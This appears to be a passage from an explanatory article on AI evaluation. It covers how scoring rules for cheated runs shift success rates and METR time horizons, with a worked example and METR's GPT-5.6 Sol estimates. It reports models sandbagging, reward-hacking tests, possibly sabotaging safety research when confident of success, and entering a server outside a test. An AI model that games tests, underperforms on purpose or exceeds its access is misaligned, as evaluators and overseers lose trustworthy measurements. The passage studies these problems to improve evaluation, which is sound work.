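This factor can never exceed 1/*u*, however many times the model fails. If *u* is 5%, one failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by about 7, and a thousand failures multiply them by 20. Someone who initially put the chance that the model had the ability at 20% would still put it at about 1.2% after a thousand failures. In the earlier example, precautions were worth taking above 1%, so no number of failures could justify going without them.

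Nobody knows the value of *u* for current models, and it may be tiny. But METR takes deliberate underperformance seriously enough to have improved its monitors for it, and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. AISI also tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and noted that sophisticated models might do so only when confident of success, which its methods might not catch.

Sandbagging matters less to someone choosing a model for work, because the work doesn't get done whether the model is unable to do it or fails on purpose. If newer models sandbagged more, it would mislead anyone tracking progress, because scores would level off while abilities kept growing. A pass is still good evidence of ability for both purposes, provided the model didn't cheat, because sandbagging can only make a model look weaker than it is.

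Evaluators have another reason to keep records of skilled runs that missed their goal. If a model fails a hacking test and then breaks into a comparable system while doing something else, the break-in is direct evidence that the test result understated the model's ability.

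## How different scoring rules change the result

Suppose a model tries 20 tasks once each. It solves eight honestly, cheats its way to a pass on six and fails the other six. Testers who agree about every one of these runs can still report three different success rates:

| What testers do with the six cheated runs | Calculation | Success rate | What this assumes the model would have done without the shortcut |
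|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8/20 | 40% | Failed all six tasks |
| Discard them | 8/14 | 57% | Passed them at the same rate as the other 14 |
| Count them as successes | 14/20 | 70% | Passed all six |

These assumptions matter if the rate is meant to describe what the model could do. Someone who only wants to know how often it did the work as intended can use the 40% without assuming anything about the other tasks.

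Discarding cheated runs can change which tasks the score describes. Suppose ten of the tasks are short and ten are long. The model solved eight short tasks and failed two, then cheated on six long tasks and failed the other four. Once testers discard the cheated runs, short tasks make up ten of the remaining 14, so the 57% is mostly a score for short tasks. Anyone who applies it to the full set is also assuming that the model would have passed more than half of the six tasks it cheated on, even though it solved no long task honestly. If the testers discard the same runs but still give short and long tasks equal weight, the score is the average of 80% and 0%, which is 40% again.

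Testers can replace the assumption with a measurement by closing the shortcut and rerunning the six tasks. If the model now solves one of them, its success rate is 9/20, or 45%. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on only six new runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for one success in six is 0.4% to 64%, so if we treat the eight legitimate passes as fixed, the overall rate could be from 40% to 59%.

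No standard correction can replace the re-test. In Cursor's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently do about three quarters of the tasks where it had copied a fix. At that rate, the model in the example would score 62% instead of 45%.

A re-test can also slightly inflate the score. If the model tried a task honestly, gave up and then cheated, the new run gives it a second chance that it didn't get on the six tasks it failed. Testers can avoid this by closing the shortcuts and running all 20 tasks again, but that takes more than three times as many runs.

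Some tests give a score for quality instead of a pass or a fail, so testers have to decide what number a cheated run should get. On two benchmarks, it gets the score the agent would have earned by achieving nothing. Cole and colleagues give it zero on the engineering benchmark OWE-Bench, which is also what the unchanged starting solution would score. They note that PostTrainBench similarly gives a cheated run the score of the model that the agent was supposed to improve.

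The result also depends on how testers combine runs. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its runs, each cheat earns full marks and nobody notices. Averaging eight runs dilutes the effect. But about 34% of sets of eight runs will contain at least one cheat (1 − 0.95⁸), and in those sets a tester who reports the best score will report the cheat's.

### How a few long tasks can move a time horizon

The choice of rule can affect METR's time horizon much more than it affects a success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The curve it fits to the results is an S-shaped one, called a logistic curve:

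P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. METR also uses the curve to find the task length for other success rates, such as 80%.

Suppose that the short tasks in the example take people one hour and the long ones take 16 hours. With only two lengths, the best-fitting curve simply follows the two success rates:

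| Treatment of cheated runs | Short tasks passed | Long tasks passed | Overall success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 40% | Just over 1 hour |
| Discarded | 8 of 10 | 0 of 4 | 57% | Just over 1 hour |
| Re-tested | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 45% | 2.9 hours |
| Successes | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 70% | 50 hours |

The highest success rate is less than twice the lowest, but the longest horizon is about 50 times the shortest. That longest horizon is three times the length of the longest task in the test, so it depends entirely on the curve keeping the same shape beyond the data.

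When a model passes nearly as many long tasks as short ones, the curve is almost flat, and a small change in its slope greatly changes where it crosses 50%. If the model passed seven long tasks instead of six, its horizon would rise from 50 hours to about 1,250. With eight passes, the curve would be flat and there would be no horizon. When the model passes few long tasks, one more has much less effect. Passing two instead of one would raise the horizon only from 2.9 hours to four.

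Discarding the cheated runs doesn't change the best estimate in this example, but makes it much less certain. Zero passes in all ten long runs rules out success rates above 26% at the 95% confidence level, while zero passes in the four runs left after discarding rules out only rates above 53%. If the model's success rate on short tasks stays at 80%, those limits correspond to horizons of about 5 and 20 hours, respectively.

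The 80% horizon in the example is one hour under every rule because the model didn't cheat on the short tasks. Real tests have tasks of many lengths, and one curve is fitted to all of them, so cheating on long tasks would probably affect the 80% horizon too. Still, it should usually change less between rules when the cheating is mostly on long tasks.

METR's results depend heavily on the longest tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its horizon of about 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

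In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It also changed or removed some tasks, some because they were easy to reward-hack. The estimated horizon of the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new selection of tasks and to chance.

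A developer could exploit this sensitivity without any cheating during the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only six samples between two and four hours when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests might raise the model's horizon without improving the model's other software skills.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

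In June 2026, METR calculated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under all three rules:

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. The result depended heavily on which cheating attempts it detected and how it treated them. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which made the interval very wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours was far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

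Discarding the cheating runs raised Sol's horizon well above the strict figure, unlike in the invented example, presumably because Sol passed some of the remaining long tasks honestly. If the model in the example had solved one of its four remaining long tasks, its horizon would have been 2.9 hours with the cheating runs counted as failures and 4.7 hours with them discarded.

Taken alone, the strict estimate looks no worse than the one for Opus 4.6, and its interval is narrower. But METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs, so they measure how much the estimate might vary by chance under a fixed scoring rule, not uncertainty about the rule itself. Sol's strict interval ends at 40 hours, well below both other estimates. By contrast, the strict and lenient figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both fell within one interval, and METR could reach the same conclusions from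 either.

Without a usable time horizon, METR relied on the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The trend is fairly weak evidence because it shows what to expect of a typical new model, not whether a particular model has departed from it. Detecting such departures is one reason to measure the horizon. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence. Sol may have cheated on those tests too, but undetected cheating would have raised its scores, so if they still looked unexceptional, the case against a sudden leap is stronger. However, METR doesn't say which scores it saw, so readers can't check this.

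OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

With other instructions, Sol might have cheated less and the three estimates might have been closer together, so the gap between them isn't a fixed property of the model either.

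Uncertainty about human times has a smaller effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing how cheats were treated changed Sol's horizon by a factor of more than 23. The same analysis found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is more reassuring about errors in the human times, which affect every model tested on the same tasks, than about cheating, which raises some models' scores much more than others'.

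### Longer tasks and human judges

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

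Adding more long tasks should make a time horizon less dependent on a handful of runs, but it won't narrow the gap between the results under the two scoring rules if the model keeps cheating at the same rate. If the example had 100 long tasks instead of ten, and 60 cheated passes instead of six, the horizon would still be just over an hour under the strict rule and about 50 hours under the lenient one.

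Some of the new tasks call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* had criticised the original suite as unrealistic, partly because programs scored all the tasks, so this new task is a step towards more realistic work.

Human grading may also make some kinds of cheating harder. It can be used for tasks that have no expected answer for a model to copy, and a person may notice that a result is empty even if it has the right format. But people can be fooled by confident writing, and an expert's time costs far more than running a program. Judges also score differently, so a difference between two models' scores might reflect who graded their work.

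### Reading the transcripts

Unless a scoring rule counts every pass as a success, someone has to work out which passes came from cheating, usually by reading transcripts.

Reviewers can miss a cheat or mistake honest work for one. Suppose reviewers in the original example miss one of the six cheats and wrongly flag one of the eight honest passes. The strict success rate is still 8/20, or 40%, because the errors cancel. But the model now appears to have passed seven short tasks and one long one, and its horizon rises from just over an hour to 2.2 hours. Labels that give the correct total may therefore still be too inaccurate for a more detailed analysis.

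How much each kind of error matters depends on how common cheating is. Imagine an AI reviewer that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest passes:

| Cheats among 1,000 passes | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | Honest passes flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | About 50 | About 85% |
| 300 | 270 | 30 | 35 | About 11% |

When cheating is rare, people need to check each flag before they change a score, as METR and Cole and colleagues do. Otherwise, they will mostly penalize honest work. Checking flags doesn't find the cheats that the AI reviewer missed. To estimate how many there are, people also have to read a random sample of the transcripts that it didn't flag. In the second row, a sample of 100 such transcripts would contain about four cheats on average.

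Reviewing only the passes creates a different bias, because it can lower a score but never raise it. It would skip failed runs like Claude Opus 4.5's on the airline task. Cole and colleagues checked every transcript for unfair failures as well as exploits.

Clear rules in the prompt, such as CAISI's warning about crashing the server, make reviewing easier, but careful reading still takes a long time. Spending half an hour on each of OWE-Bench's 2,912 transcripts would take one person 1,456 hours, or about 36 full-time weeks. Half an hour may well be too little for a run that can last 18 hours. AI reviewers make the work feasible, but METR found that the agents it used in the Hugging Face investigation were often unreliable.

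Re-testing can be cheap if cheating is rare. At list prices, the costs that Cole and colleagues report for each model total about $216,000 across all runs. Repeating the 38 runs that contained an exploit attempt would cost less than $9,000, even if each cost as much as the most expensive model's average run. This estimate excludes specialised hardware and the staff time needed to close the shortcuts. If a model cheats as often as Sol, testers might have to repeat a large part of the evaluation, and the model might find another shortcut.

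### Reporting the parts separately

Testers don't have to fit all of this into one number. They could report the honest success rate, the cheating rate, the range between scoring rules and any notable act that nobody had asked for. For the model in the example, the report might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest successes | 8 of 20 runs (40%): 8 of 10 on short tasks, none of 10 on long tasks |
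| Cheating | 6 of 20 runs (30%), all on long tasks and all successful |
| Range between scoring rules | 40% to 70%; 45% after re-testing the cheated tasks |
| Notable unrequested acts | In one run, the model entered a server outside the test; reviewers read all 20 transcripts |

Parts of this are already common. METR published all three estimates for Sol, and Cole and colleagues released the original scores of the runs they set to zero. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes a separate rate of reward hacking for each model. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash over 25 test scenarios.

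A cheating rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test. Gray Swan reports a cheating rate of 50.9% for Grok 4.7. On OWE-Bench, no model attempted an exploit in more than 11 of its 208 runs, so Grok's rate there was at most 5.3%. The tests differ in how many opportunities to cheat they offer, and they may differ in what they count as cheating.

Testers also need to say whether the cheating rate is a share of all runs or only of passes. In the example, six cheats are 30% of the runs but 43% of the passes. Testers should also report attempted and successful cheating separately, because a model may try to cheat without gaining anything, as happened in 30 of the 38 cases on OWE-Bench.

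Failed attempts to cheat can also make the range misleading. Suppose that two of the six failures in the example were failed attempts to cheat on tasks that the model could have done honestly. Its success rate without cheating could then be as high as 80%, above the range's upper end of 70%. If reviewers missed some cheats, the rate could also be below the lower end. The range therefore shows only how the scoring rule for detected cheats affects the result, and it needs a separate confidence interval.

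Publishing a range also gives people a choice of numbers to quote. A company could advertise the 70% while a critic repeats the 40% from the same report. Testers can reduce this problem by naming the main figure before they see any results. They should also avoid ranking two models whose order depends on the scoring rule, unless a re-test separates them.

The list of unrequested acts is the hardest part to standardise. Testers who read 2,000 transcripts will find more surprising behaviour than testers who read 20, even in the same model. Testers therefore have to report whether the model did the same thing in fresh runs, how many transcripts they read and what they were looking for, since an empty list means very little if nobody looked.

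Evaluators who score an unmet goal as a failure would still get most of what they want from a report that lists the honest success rate and the cheating rate separately, since cheating never adds to the honest success rate. But they could no longer present 40% as the whole result, because the cheating rate shows that the model's ability on six tasks is still unknown.

Under a rule that counts the skill shown, a failing mark would no longer hide a break-in, and testers would have a reason to investigate it properly. The drawback is that the break-in earns no points on the original task.

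A wide range of scores would show how much the result depends on runs that the test failed to control. Those who blame the test could use that range to argue for repairs and a re-test, but they would have to leave the faulty runs in the public record, where readers might hold them against the model.

Under any of these scoring rules, evaluators would still have to decide which runs were cheating. In the example, accepting one of the six cheated runs as honest raises the lower end of the range from 40% to 45%, and the strict time horizon from just over an hour to 2.9 hours.
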